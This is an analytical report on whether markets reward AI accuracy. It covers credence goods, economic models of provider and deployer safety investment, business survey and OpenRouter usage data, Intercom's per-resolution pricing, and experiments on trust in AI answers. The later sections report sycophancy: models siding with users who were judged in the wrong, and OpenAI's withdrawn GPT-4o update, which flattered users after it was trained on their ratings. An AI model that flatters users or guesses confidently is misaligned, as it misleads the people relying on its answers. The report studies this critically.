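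Buyers can also have trouble judging a product's quality after they have used it. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, explains the usual classification. Buyers can inspect search goods, such as clothes, before they pay, and they learn the quality of experience goods, such as wine, by using them. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality buyers can't judge well even after use. Car repairs are a common example. The owner can tell that the car runs, but not whether it needed the new part.

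Model outputs can be search, experience or credence goods. A program that crashes the first time someone runs it is an experience good. A summary of a lease that leaves out an unusual clause is a credence good for most tenants, who may never learn that the clause was there. For a property lawyer who can check it against the lease, the same summary is closer to a search good.

A company that wants to keep its customers has more reason to fix errors they will notice than errors they won't, even if the unnoticed errors do more harm. The HalluHard results fit this incentive, since web search removed invented references more effectively than unsupported claims. But they don't prove that the incentive contributed to the difference, because part of the cause was technical.

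### Customers who would have bought anyway

A seller that charges everyone the same price may provide too little quality, even when every buyer can see it. Spence (1975), in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation*, argued that this happens because prices can't show how much quality is worth to customers who are not close to leaving.

Suppose a chatbot's customers are 90 hobbyists, who would pay up to $20 a month, and 10 lawyers, who would pay up to $100. The most profitable single price is $20, which brings in $2,000 a month from all 100 customers, compared with $1,000 from the lawyers alone at $100. Suppose better accuracy is worth an extra $1 a month to each hobbyist and $60 to each lawyer, or $690 in total. The company can raise its price only to $21 without losing the hobbyists, so it collects an extra $100 a month. If the improvement costs $300 a month, it is worth more to customers than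 it costs, but the company would lose $200 a month by making it.

This problem shrinks if the company can sell lawyers a separate, more expensive product, and AI companies do sell several plans. The company's incentive depends on which customers are undecided, so it could also favour accuracy. If hobbyists have already signed up and the undecided customers are law firms waiting for the error rate to fall below 2%, the company has good reason to improve accuracy, even in ways hobbyists hardly care about. Spence analysed a monopoly, and AI companies have competitors, but any company with some control over its price faces a version of this problem.

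Errors also harm people who are not customers, such as someone a chatbot falsely accuses or a patient whose doctor relied on a bad summary. In the checking example, suppose $50 of the $500 loss falls on the user and $450 on somebody else. The user then stops checking once the error rate is below 10%. At a 5% error rate, an unchecked answer is worth $7.00 to the user, but it does $15.50 more harm than good when the other person's losses are included. The user is happy with the product and sees little reason to pay for a better one. Liability law can shift some of the other person's loss to the user or the seller.

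### Reputation and repeat business

Sellers often supply good quality even when buyers can't check it in advance, because they want those buyers to come back. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when the prospect of repeat sales is enough to make a firm keep its promises about quality. They assumed that no court enforces these promises and that managers care only about money. A firm that sells low quality at a high-quality price makes a one-time gain and then loses its future customers. It will keep its promise only if the profit it expects from those customers is worth more than the gain.

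A firm must therefore profit from its good reputation. If competition pushes the price down to the cost of producing high quality, the firm makes no profit on future sales and loses nothing when customers leave, so it will always cheat on quality. To prevent this, buyers have to pay more than that cost. Klein and Leffler compare this premium to "protection money".

A simplified version of their condition gives the minimum premium. Suppose poor quality saves the seller *s* per sale, the interest rate is *r* per period, and sales stay constant. If all customers discover the poor quality after one period, the premium must be at least *r* × *s* per sale. For a saving of $1 and an interest rate of 5%, the minimum premium is 5 cents.

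Klein and Leffler add that the premium must be higher if customers are less likely to find out that the seller has cut quality. If they have a chance *q* of finding out in each period, the same reasoning gives a minimum premium of *r* × *s* / *q*. At a 10% chance, the premium rises to 50 cents. At 1% it is $5, which is five times what the seller saves by cutting quality, and many buyers would settle for the poor product. For a pure credence good, *q* is close to zero and no realistic premium is enough. Reputation therefore does the least to prevent errors that users have the most trouble catching themselves.

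The mechanism also requires buyers to know who made the product, and a bank's customer may not know which company built the model behind the bank's chatbot. It also fails if everyone knows when the firm will stop selling. A firm that is about to close has no future sales to protect, so buyers will expect poor quality in its final period. The firm then has no reason to maintain quality in the period before that either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period.

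A company has more reason to make its model reliable when it expects its sales to grow, because it has more future business to lose. By that standard, AI companies have a strong reason to protect their reputations. Spending that a company can't recover also strengthens the incentive. Money spent on a brand works like a deposit that the company loses if customers leave. A data centre is a weaker deposit because the company could rent it to somebody else.

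*Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (Iyidogan and Ozkes, 2025) applies this theory to companies that buy answers from a model provider, check them and resell them. Checking costs money, and users can't see how much a reseller does. But they do see hallucinations, and a user who gets one leaves for good. If future business is worth nothing to resellers, they check nothing. If it is worth enough to sustain a market, they check more as the share of users with high stakes grows.

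In the paper's numerical example, the cheaper of two models hallucinates 20% of the time. One unit of checking costs the reseller 0.125 and halves the rate to about 10%. But for users to be confident that the reseller has an incentive to check, the price must include a further markup of about 0.19, which is more than the checking itself costs.

The result that high-stakes users lead to more checking is plausible for medicine and law, but it assumes that users recognise every hallucination immediately and can't check answers themselves. Users of a credence good can't recognise errors that way. The second assumption also fails in the checking example, where the person with $50,000 at stake checked everything and so gained little from a better model. Whether sectors like medicine push sellers towards accuracy therefore depends partly on whether professionals would stop checking if the product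 were good enough.

### A provider and its deployers

When a deployer builds a product on a provider's model, either company can pay to make the product more reliable. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, asks how they divide the work. Tsoy uses "safety" to mean avoiding everyday failures, such as toxic replies or a travel agency's chatbot giving unqualified legal advice about cancellations, and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks.

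The model has one provider and at least two competing deployers, who make their decisions in this order:

1. The provider chooses how much safety data to collect and train on. Call this *n*.
2. Each deployer bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each deployer chooses how much safety data of its own to add. Call this *k*.
4. The deployers compete by deciding how much to produce.

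When the product fails, only the deployers lose money, through fines or damage to their reputation. The provider still has a reason to make the model safer, because deployers will pay a higher fee for a model that reduces those losses.

A deployer's cost per unit of output is *a* + *b* / *N*^β. Here *a* is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model, *b* / *N*^β is the extra cost of an imperfect one, and *N* is the effective amount of safety data. The extra cost follows a power law, so each further reduction of the same size takes more data than the last. If β is 0.5, halving the extra cost takes four times as much data.

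The provider's data is less useful to a travel agency than the agency's own records, so the provider's *n* data points count as only *n*^ρ, where ρ is between 0 and 1. The total is *N* = *k* + *n*^ρ. A deployer adds data until one more data point costs as much as it saves, and the total at which that happens is k_m. Its own contribution is whatever the provider has left to do:

k* = max(0, k_m − n^ρ)

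With k_m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, this gives:

| Provider's data (n) | What it is worth to a deployer | Deployer adds (k*) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| 25 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 100 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 144 | 12 | 0 | 12 |

As the provider raises its contribution from 1 to 100, the deployers cut theirs by the same amount, and the product gets no safer. The provider's work still saves every deployer from doing the same job separately, but a customer would notice an improvement only once the provider contributed more than 100.

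### Who invests too much and who too little

Tsoy finds that competing deployers generally invest more in reliability than would maximise the industry's total profit. When one travel agency makes its chatbot more reliable, part of its gain comes from taking business from other agencies, which doesn't increase that total.

For example, with ten deployers, moderately similar products (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), β = 0.5 and k_m still at 10, the formulas put the total that maximises industry profit at only about 4. If consumers' gains from cheaper products also count, the best total is about 9.6, almost what the market delivers.

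The provider, by contrast, may invest too little. It has already paid for its data by the time it bargains with the deployers, and they keep part of the benefit. Suppose the ten deployers have the same bargaining power as the provider, pay a flat subscription on top of running costs, and pay the same as the provider for each data point. The provider then chooses an *n* of about 6, while 25 would maximize the industry's profit. The deployers would pay for the difference as a group, but each bargains alone.

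In this example, each deployer makes up for the provider's shortfall by adding 7.5 instead of 5, so the total is still 10. The product is more expensive but no less safe. The total falls only when the best choice for the provider would have exceeded what the deployers want for themselves.

The provider's investment also depends on the type of fee, and it is lower if deployers pay by the token, as API customers typically do. A per-token fee makes each extra sale more expensive for the deployer, which then sells less and loses ground to its competitors. Each dollar the provider collects this way therefore costs the deployer more than a dollar, so fees end up lower and the provider earns less from improving the model.

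More competition doesn't always produce more safety. With the same settings and a market of fixed size, going from two deployers to ten cuts the total from about 17 to 10, because each deployer sells less and so gains less from a lower cost per sale. At thirty deployers, the provider does all the work and the total is about 6. With more than thirty, the total rises slightly because the provider's data helps every deployer it serves. Whether competition makes AI products reliable therefore depends partly on whether it leaves each company with enough sales to justify the work.

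### How much depends on the assumptions

For everyday errors, the most questionable assumption is about *b*, the extra cost to a deployer of an imperfect model, because *b* depends on customers or regulators finding out about failures. If three quarters of a chatbot's errors are never discovered, *b* falls by three quarters, and in the ten-deployer example k_m falls from 10 to about 4. Competition then pushes deployers to improve reliability only where customers can see it.

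The paper's main measure of welfare also leaves out the harm that errors do to consumers. Tsoy includes this harm in an appendix, and doing so can reverse the finding that deployers do enough. If consumers suffer uncompensated harm equal to the deployers' own extra cost, and training could eventually remove all of it, the best total in the ten-deployer example rises from 9.6 to about 14.5, while the market total stays at 10. If training can't remove a large part of the harm, including it can have the opposite effect, because safer products sell more and more sales mean more of that harm.

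Tsoy's model has only one provider, which looks like a serious limitation because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete in the actual market. Tsoy suggests that having several providers would lower fees but leave investment unchanged. In that extension, however, providers find their deployers before deciding how much to invest, so they can't win customers by making their models more reliable. The model therefore doesn't measure the incentive one would most expect competition between providers to create. The appendix also covers deployers that use a free, downloadable model. They get no safety work from a provider, and the total amount of safety work is generally lower.

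In the main model, the provider is not liable for failures. Tsoy finds that moving part of the deployers' existing liability to the provider only raises the provider's fee. Adding new liability increases investment if training can prevent most failures. If it can't, the extra cost mainly makes the business less profitable, and investment may fall.

The results on regulation assume perfect enforcement, which requires an auditor who can measure how often a product fails. This is difficult when the failures are hard to recognise. A minimum standard for deployers has no effect if it is below k_m and raises the total if it is above. A minimum for the provider can leave the total unchanged. In the ten-deployer example, requiring an *n* of 25 would make deployers cut their own work from 7.5 to 5. Very strict rules could drive companies out of the market.

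Finally, the economic model assumes that extra safety data never makes a product less useful. This fits a company that teaches its AI more facts, but not one that reduces errors by making its AI decline more questions, since some of the lost answers would have been right.

### When a weak rule lowers quality

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) reaches a more worrying conclusion with a simpler model. One provider brings a product up to some level of safety, and one deployer then raises that level. They share the revenue, which rises with the final level. The provider's cost is the square of the level it reaches, and the deployer's cost is the square of the amount it adds.

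If the provider and the deployer split the revenue equally and there is no regulation, the provider stops at 0.25, the deployer adds another 0.25, and the product reaches 0.5. Each makes a profit of 0.1875.

If a regulator now requires the deployer's product to reach at least 0.49, a level it already exceeds, the provider can do nothing and leave the deployer to meet the standard alone. Going from 0 to 0.49 costs the deployer 0.2401 and earns it 0.245, so it stays in business with almost no profit. The provider's profit rises to 0.245, and the product ends up at 0.49, worse than with no rule. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any split of the revenue that gives both sides something, some weak rule on the deployer alone has this effect.

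Rules on both companies can do better. If the provider must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the final product must reach 1, each company makes 0.25, so both are better off and the product is twice as safe. A simple promise wouldn't achieve this, because once the provider had reached 0.5, the deployer would make more money by stopping at 0.75, and the provider would regret having invested so much. This may help explain why companies sometimes ask for regulation of their own industry.

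Tsoy does not find the backfiring effect, and attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler costs and lack of competition and bargaining. The formulas suggest a more specific explanation. In Laufer and colleagues' model, an unregulated deployer adds the same amount whatever the provider has done, so a provider that cuts back gets a worse product and less revenue. A rule protects the provider from that loss by forcing the deployer to make up the shortfall. In Tsoy's model, deployers make up the shortfall even without a rule, because they aim for a fixed total. The provider also bargains over its fee after investing, so it can't cut back and still collect the same share.

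Neither paper tests its model against data, but real deployers probably include both types. A bank that keeps adding guardrails until its chatbot meets an internal standard will make up for a careless provider. A small business that runs the same few checks on whatever model it buys will pass the provider's errors on to its customers.

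## Do business customers pay for reliability?

The argument that business customers pay for reliability is that they can measure failures and switch models. A business that uses a model thousands of times a day can measure how often the model fails, unlike someone who asks a chatbot an occasional question. Those failures cost the business money in refunds, rework and lost customers. Because it buys access through an API, it can quickly start sending the same requests to a different model. A provider whose model makes too many mistakes should therefore lose its most valuable customers.

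In practice, many businesses don't measure errors, and purchasing data can't show whether those that change supplier do it because of errors.

### Do businesses measure errors?

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned phone interviews with 3,500 businesses between February and May 2025. According to DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* (2026), 16% were using AI. Of those, 67% reported significant human input or checking of its outputs, 17% some, 10% a little and 2% none.

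A business can check AI outputs without measuring how often they are wrong. In 100 follow-up interviews, only a few businesses had a set procedure for checking, usually a checklist. Businesses mostly left checking to whoever had used the AI. One large business said of its time-saving uses of ChatGPT that "there is no oversight required". If a worker corrects a false date in a blog post without recording it, the business never learns whether the model makes that kind of mistake once in ten posts or once in a thousand.

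Businesses with more at stake probably do more to measure how well AI works for them. Before deploying AI, mid-sized and large firms often formally analysed the return on their investment, while the smallest relied on trial and error. The median firm that could say what it spent on AI in 2024 spent £2,000, which wouldn't pay for much testing. The argument that business customers pay for reliability is more plausible for those who each bring Anthropic at least $100,000 a year.

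### What errors have led businesses to do

Some businesses have withdrawn or cut back an AI product because of its mistakes. CNET, a technology news site, paused its AI-written articles in January 2023 after it had to correct 41 of 77. Google restricted its AI Overviews in May 2024 after users posted errors such as advice to put glue on pizza. Apple suspended its AI summaries of news alerts in January 2025 after BBC readers received one with the false claim that a murder suspect had shot himself.

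Outsiders exposed the errors in all of these cases, which fits the theory that companies fix the mistakes other people can see. The cases are weaker evidence about competition between providers, because Apple and Google were using their own models, so no supplier lost a sale.

In 2024 Klarna, a payments company, announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. The next year its chief executive said that too much attention to cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. No single embarrassing error prompted the change. Klarna kept the assistant, and quality here means more than accuracy.

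An organisation can also keep a product despite its errors. New York City added warnings to its business chatbot but kept it online after reporters exposed its illegal advice in 2024. Cases like these reach the news because something went wrong in public, so they can't show how often businesses drop a product over errors or keep it anyway.

### Do errors hold back adoption?

If errors cost businesses a lot of money, firms should name them as a reason for not using AI. Official surveys show little sign of this. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) found in June 2026 that 35% of businesses with ten or more staff used AI, and that 41% had met no barriers to adoption in the previous three months. Lack of expertise was among the most common barriers, affecting about 18% of firms with 100 to 249 staff. Cost was a barrier for 7% to 14% of firms, depending on their size. In DSIT's survey,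 71% of businesses hadn't identified a use for AI and 60% lacked the skills.

However, DSIT's published list of barriers has no entry for inaccurate output. Firms worried about accuracy could only have chosen a related barrier, such as ethical concerns, or "other", which 5% chose. YouGov, a polling company, surveyed small UK businesses that use software, and 65% named reliability and accuracy as a top barrier to adopting AI, ahead of data security at 51%. The two surveys questioned different kinds of business, but the different answer options probably explain much of the gap between their results.

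In DSIT's interviews, accuracy and data security were the most common challenges that businesses described in deploying AI safely, yet most said their concerns hadn't stopped or delayed them. Most of these businesses seem willing to use AI despite its errors. When asked why they were interested in AI, 65% mentioned efficiency or productivity and only 5% mentioned quality or accuracy.

Consultancies and software vendors also publish surveys in which executives rank accuracy high among their worries. These surveys are weak evidence because the publisher often sells a remedy for the problem, may recruit respondents from its own clients, and chooses which answers to offer. Executives can also name a worry without spending money on it, so records of what businesses buy are better evidence.

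### What customers follow when they choose a model

The best public records come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models through a single connection. Changing models there takes very little work, so if customers left models because of errors, the records should show them switching.

Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, tracked daily use on OpenRouter from January to April 2025. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, use of its predecessor fell immediately, but use of competing models didn't visibly change. A month later Google brought out Gemini 2.5 Pro, which charged $1.25 per million tokens of input against Claude's $3. It also scored 73% on a programming test on which Claude, without its extended reasoning mode, scored 60%. Use of Gemini grew quickly but stayed below Claude's. (Google limited how much developers could use the first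 version, which explains part of this.)

So Claude's customers chose it for more than price or benchmark scores. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have had qualities the benchmarks missed, a stronger brand, or a better fit with particular programming tools. The qualities the benchmarks missed could include fewer mistakes in everyday work, but also more readable code.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) extended this work through 2025 and added records from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, whose customers are probably larger and more established. In any given month, more than half of the Azure firms used only one model. Most of those that used several still relied on one for over 90% of their usage, so they seem to have been trying out the others more than relying on them.

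Customers who keep using a model aren't necessarily satisfied with its accuracy. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* describes it as surprising that older models keep users when they are so easy to replace, and suggests that trying a new model may cost more than it seems. Unreliability could be part of that cost, because a business that has learned where its current model goes wrong and built checks around those failures would have to repeat that work for a model that fails in other places.

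More recently, customers have moved towards cheap models. Models are mainly either closed, meaning customers can use them only on their developers' terms, or open, meaning anyone can download and run them. Closed models had about 75% of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025. By July 2026, closed models from the four leading US laboratories had only 23% of its traffic, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Use of these models was still growing, but use of other models grew much faster. One startup, Lindy, reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to the Chinese company DeepSeek's models. The paper presents this as a response to price.

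Token share can be a misleading measure of what customers pay for. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis (2026) estimate that open models cost about 90% less than comparable closed ones. If the four laboratories charged ten times as much per token as everyone else on OpenRouter, they would still receive about 75% of the spending with 23% of the tokens.

Demirer and colleagues also compared companies that host the same open model to estimate how strongly customers respond to price and speed. A host that charged 10% more handled about 10% fewer tokens, while a 10% longer wait for the first word was associated with only about 1% fewer. Some of this is due to OpenRouter's software, which sends requests to cheaper hosts unless the customer picks one. Because the hosts run the same model, its quality can't explain these differences, but the comparison also can't measure how customers respond to accuracy.

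### Telling reliability from capability

To find out whether customers pay for reliability, a researcher would compare equally capable models that differ in how often they are wrong. Demirer and colleagues measured capability with an Artificial Analysis index of eight benchmarks, which covered areas such as science, mathematics, programming and long documents. None of the benchmarks tested for hallucination, so the data can't distinguish customers who paid extra for a model that hallucinates less from those who paid extra for a well-known brand.

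Some pairs of models are equally accurate but hallucinate at different rates, as Grok 4 and GPT-5 did on AA-Omniscience when that benchmark launched. Neither Fradkin nor Demirer and colleagues compared sales within such a pair.

Their data do show demand for capability. The price of a model as capable as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years. Customers used the savings to move to better models, and the average price they paid stayed at about $1 per million input tokens throughout 2025. The median token's score on the index, which runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.30 in January to 0.44 by the end of the year. More capable models tend to know more facts, so these customers were also buying some accuracy, whether or not that was their aim.

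Capability explains only part of what customers paid. Across 152 models, the index score alone accounted for about 10% of the variation in price. Whether a model was open or closed mattered far more. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* cites an estimate that moving usage to open models would save the global AI economy around $25 billion a year. Customers who pass up savings that large must either value something the index leaves out or find it expensive to switch. Demirer and colleagues mention brand reputation, privacy, customer support and abilities that benchmarks miss. Reliability could be another factor, but its share can't be worked out from the data.

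*State of AI* (2026), an industry report on OpenRouter's data, infers from the heavy use of expensive models that many users will pay more for "quality, capabilities, or stability". A business gets all three together when it chooses a model, so this evidence can't show which of them the business is paying for.

The models people choose and the prices they pay also vary by use. In late 2025, OpenRouter users chose the most capable models for programming, with an average score of 0.51, compared with 0.32 for translation. People working on search engine optimisation (getting web pages to rank higher in search results) paid the most, at $1.40 per million tokens of input. Legal users paid $0.16, the lowest price the paper quotes for any use.

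We would expect the opposite if the customers with the most to lose paid the most. Lawyers can afford better. Reading a long contract of 30,000 tokens costs about half a cent at the average price legal users pay and about four cents at the highest price, a difference too small to matter to a law firm.

There are several possible explanations. OpenRouter's customers are mostly young software companies, and a few of them may have been sorting legal documents in bulk, where a single mistake matters little. Law firms may instead buy specialised products for a fee per lawyer, and those purchases wouldn't appear in these data. Or lawyers may check everything anyway, in which case they gain little from a somewhat better model unless it crosses the checking threshold described in the previous section.

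The figures also fit the theory that sellers earn more from quality that buyers can see, since buyers can judge code more easily than legal summaries. But programming needs more capability than most other uses, so the figures would be the same if customers paid only for capability.

### Paying only for resolved cases

A contract could tie the seller's income directly to reliability. Pricing by outcome is already in use in customer service, though Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, described it as something for the future. Intercom, which sells customer service software, has an AI agent called Fin that answers questions from its clients' customers. According to Stripe, which handles the billing, clients pay 99 cents for each conversation Fin resolves.

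Intercom reports that Fin resolves 67% of conversations on average. At that rate, a client with 10,000 conversations a month would pay $6,633 for 6,700 resolutions, or 99 cents each. Intercom earns nothing from this fee on the other 3,300 conversations, but it still pays to run the model for them. If running it costs 20 cents per conversation (an invented figure), Intercom keeps $4,633 after those costs. Raising the resolution rate by five percentage points would add $495, or about 11%, to what it keeps. Under per-token pricing, the same improvement would earn nothing extra unless it led the client to use the product more.

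Intercom's co-founder, Des Traynor, said in Tech Disruptors' *Intercom Co-Founder on Outcome-Based AI Pricing Model* (2026) that "we're charging when we did the work properly". Intercom's published terms are looser. Intercom counts a resolution if the customer confirms that Fin's last answer was satisfactory, even with just "Ok thanks", or leaves without asking for more help, which it calls an assumed resolution. According to Macha, a competitor, 24 hours of silence counts as an assumed resolution. My AskAI's *Intercom Fin AI Pricing Explained* (2026), also from a competitor, adds that Intercom's own model decides which conversations count.

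Suppose a customer asks to return a coat bought 45 days ago, when the shop's limit is 30 days. If Fin says yes, the customer types "Ok thanks" and Intercom earns 99 cents. The mistake comes to light later, when the shop refuses the return or pays for it. If Fin instead says that it isn't sure and passes the customer to a person, Intercom usually earns nothing. (It does charge for some handoffs that the client has set up in advance.)

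The terms can therefore reward guessing. Suppose Fin has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly, and customers notice only half of its wrong answers. If Fin answers, Intercom gets paid 99 cents in 80% of cases, or 79 cents on average. Suppose also that each conversation Fin closes saves the client $6 of staff time, but each unnoticed error costs the client $50. Compared with sending the question straight to a person, the client gains an average of $4.01 from closed conversations, after paying Intercom, and loses an average of $10 from errors. The client is therefore about $6 worse off on average, even though Intercom earns money from the answer.

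These numbers are invented, and both companies would gain if errors cost less or the agent were more accurate. Intercom also wants clients to renew, and clients can check the transcripts for bad answers. But the client's own checking and Intercom's concern for its reputation would offer the same protection under any other kind of fee. A stricter contract could have an independent grader check a random sample of assumed resolutions and require Intercom to refund the client for the wrong ones. Confident errors would then cost Intercom money, although somebody would have to pay for the grading.

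Outcome pricing works best when customers quickly find out whether the answer was right, as they do with a password reset. It works least well for questions about policies, rights or medicines, where a customer can be satisfied with a false answer.

### Cheap models and human review

A sceptic could say that businesses don't need reliable models, because they can buy a cheap one and have their staff check its work. A good deal of evidence fits this view. Most UK firms that use AI report significant checking. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 66% of US firms using AI used it only to help with tasks that people still do. Its survey drew about 117,000 responses, but only around one firm in ten replied. The move to open models also shows that many customers will give up a leading brand if the price is low enough.

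Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* predicts that customers who gain little from a better model will take the cheap one, while those who gain a lot will stay with premium products. A firm that has to check every output, because of a regulator or its own rules, will tend to gain little from a better model and choose the cheap one, even if its work is serious.

Such a firm still pays for reliability by paying its own staff to check the model's output, and it usually spends far more on this than on tokens. The provider sees only a customer who chose on price. It could earn some of the money spent on checking if it made its model dependable enough for the firm to check less, and convinced the firm of this. A firm that keeps no record of the errors its staff correct would have trouble knowing when it could safely check less.

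Staff can't review every output, either. In DSIT's survey, 46% of the businesses using or planning to use AI named customer service as one area of current or planned use, and a chat assistant's answer normally reaches the customer before an employee could read it. These businesses can add automatic checks or pass difficult questions to a person, but employees can't check every answer before it is sent. They have more reason than most to pay a provider for fewer errors, at least those their customers would notice.

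## Do consumers reward accurate answers or confident ones?

A business can count its chatbot's mistakes, but a person who asks about a rash or a tax rule usually has only the answer itself, and experiments suggest that people can't judge its accuracy well from that. They prefer a definite answer to none, even when they suspect it is wrong, and they like answers that agree with them. It is less clear whether they stay with a company that supplies such answers, because most experiments measure ratings or stated intentions, and companies publish little about why users leave.

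### Telling right answers from wrong ones

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people can spot a model's mistakes. The 301 participants saw questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and a version of GPT-4o had answered trivia questions.

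The researchers calculated how often a person rated a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. The 122 people who saw the models' ordinary explanations scored 59% to 60%, while the models' internal probabilities scored 75% to 78%. The internal probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the explanations conveyed little of it to readers.

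The other 179 participants saw explanations of different lengths. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third kind gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". People had more confidence in answers with longer explanations but were no better at judging them, scoring 54% with the long explanations and 57% with no reasoning.

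In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also gave their own answers, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. All three models are now old, and today's would make fewer mistakes on these questions, but the remaining mistakes are probably no easier for a layperson to spot.

A smaller experiment found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Reading the model's explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 61% to 63%.

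AI advice can also remove doubts people would otherwise have. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people who could consult an AI were less willing to suspend judgement than people who answered the same questions alone. This was true even when the AI's advice was wrong and participants had an incentive to be accurate. Someone who no longer feels unsure has little reason to check the answer, and may never find out that the chatbot was wrong.

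### When the model expresses doubt

People respond to a model's expressions of doubt. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants had less confidence in an answer that began "I am not sure" than in one that began "I am somewhat sure". When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers were no more accurate, though, probably because they knew too little about the topics to replace a doubtful answer with a better one.

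In ordinary use, a model's wording is a poor guide to whether its answer is correct. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75% of models' wrong answers contained no expression of doubt. Hedges did carry some information, since 64% of hedged answers were wrong, but a user who trusted every unhedged answer on this test would still have been misled 40% of the time.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) compared ideal hedges with realistic ones. When hedges appeared on exactly the turns where the model was wrong, people accepted 34% of those errors, down from 59%. When the model's own uncertainty determined where the hedges went, 29 of the 42 fell on errors and 13 on correct turns, and the changes in acceptance were too small to distinguish from chance. A company that makes its model's hedges somewhat more accurate may therefore see little change in how people use it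 and have trouble charging for the improvement.

### A preference for agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

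The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people each described a real conflict from their own lives to a chatbot and discussed it for eight turns. The chatbot approved of their conduct for half the participants and disapproved for the other half. Those who got approval felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the responses 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use the chatbot again for similar questions. Participants often described the approving chatbot as "objective" or "fair".

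Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem, because developers have little incentive to remove something that brings users back. The experiment only partly supports this. According to the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, the disapproving chatbot was told to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", and most people would avoid a chatbot that harsh. There was no neutral version, so the results don't show that people prefer flattery to a tactful, honest answer. The 13% is also a stated intention after one conversation, and the conversations were about personal conflicts, which often have no correct answer.

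### What a company learns from its users

Companies collect user ratings of answers, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and can use them in post-training. A rating records what the user thought at the time, so it can reveal only the errors the user noticed.

People can even rate errors above honest refusals. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people in the United States rate a chatbot's responses to 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. For each question, the researchers prepared a true answer, a false answer and a refusal, and showed each participant one of them. People were most satisfied with the true answers and least satisfied with the refusals.

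In the group that saw no refusals, half the answers were false and satisfaction averaged 3.38 out of 5. False answers scored about 0.75 below true ones across the experiment, which implies an average of roughly 3.0 for the false answers in this group. A refusal without a reason scored about 1.2. Adding a short reason, such as conflicting information, raised this to 1.9 when refusals were rare but made no clear difference when they were more frequent. Participants rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones, so they were not simply fooled.

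Training a model only on these ratings would teach it to answer every question, including those it was certain to get wrong. The participants had not chosen the questions and had nothing at stake, so someone who needed a correct drug dose might rate the answers differently. But people also rate real chatbots' answers before they know whether those answers were right.

Retention (whether users keep coming back) is a slower signal but is more closely tied to what the company earns. It can reflect errors that people discover a week later, but it also reflects price, speed and habit. With credence goods, users may never discover the error. Time spent is even harder to interpret, because a person may ask five follow-up questions out of interest in the subject or because they still don't have a clear answer.

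### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI gave user ratings more weight in training GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the resulting version was so flattering that the company withdrew it within days. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

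According to the second account, several reward signals score the model's answers during post-training, based on criteria such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed.

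The new model generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, which cover subjects such as mathematics, programming and chat, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model was "slightly off", but the launch process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI chose to go with the users' approval over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

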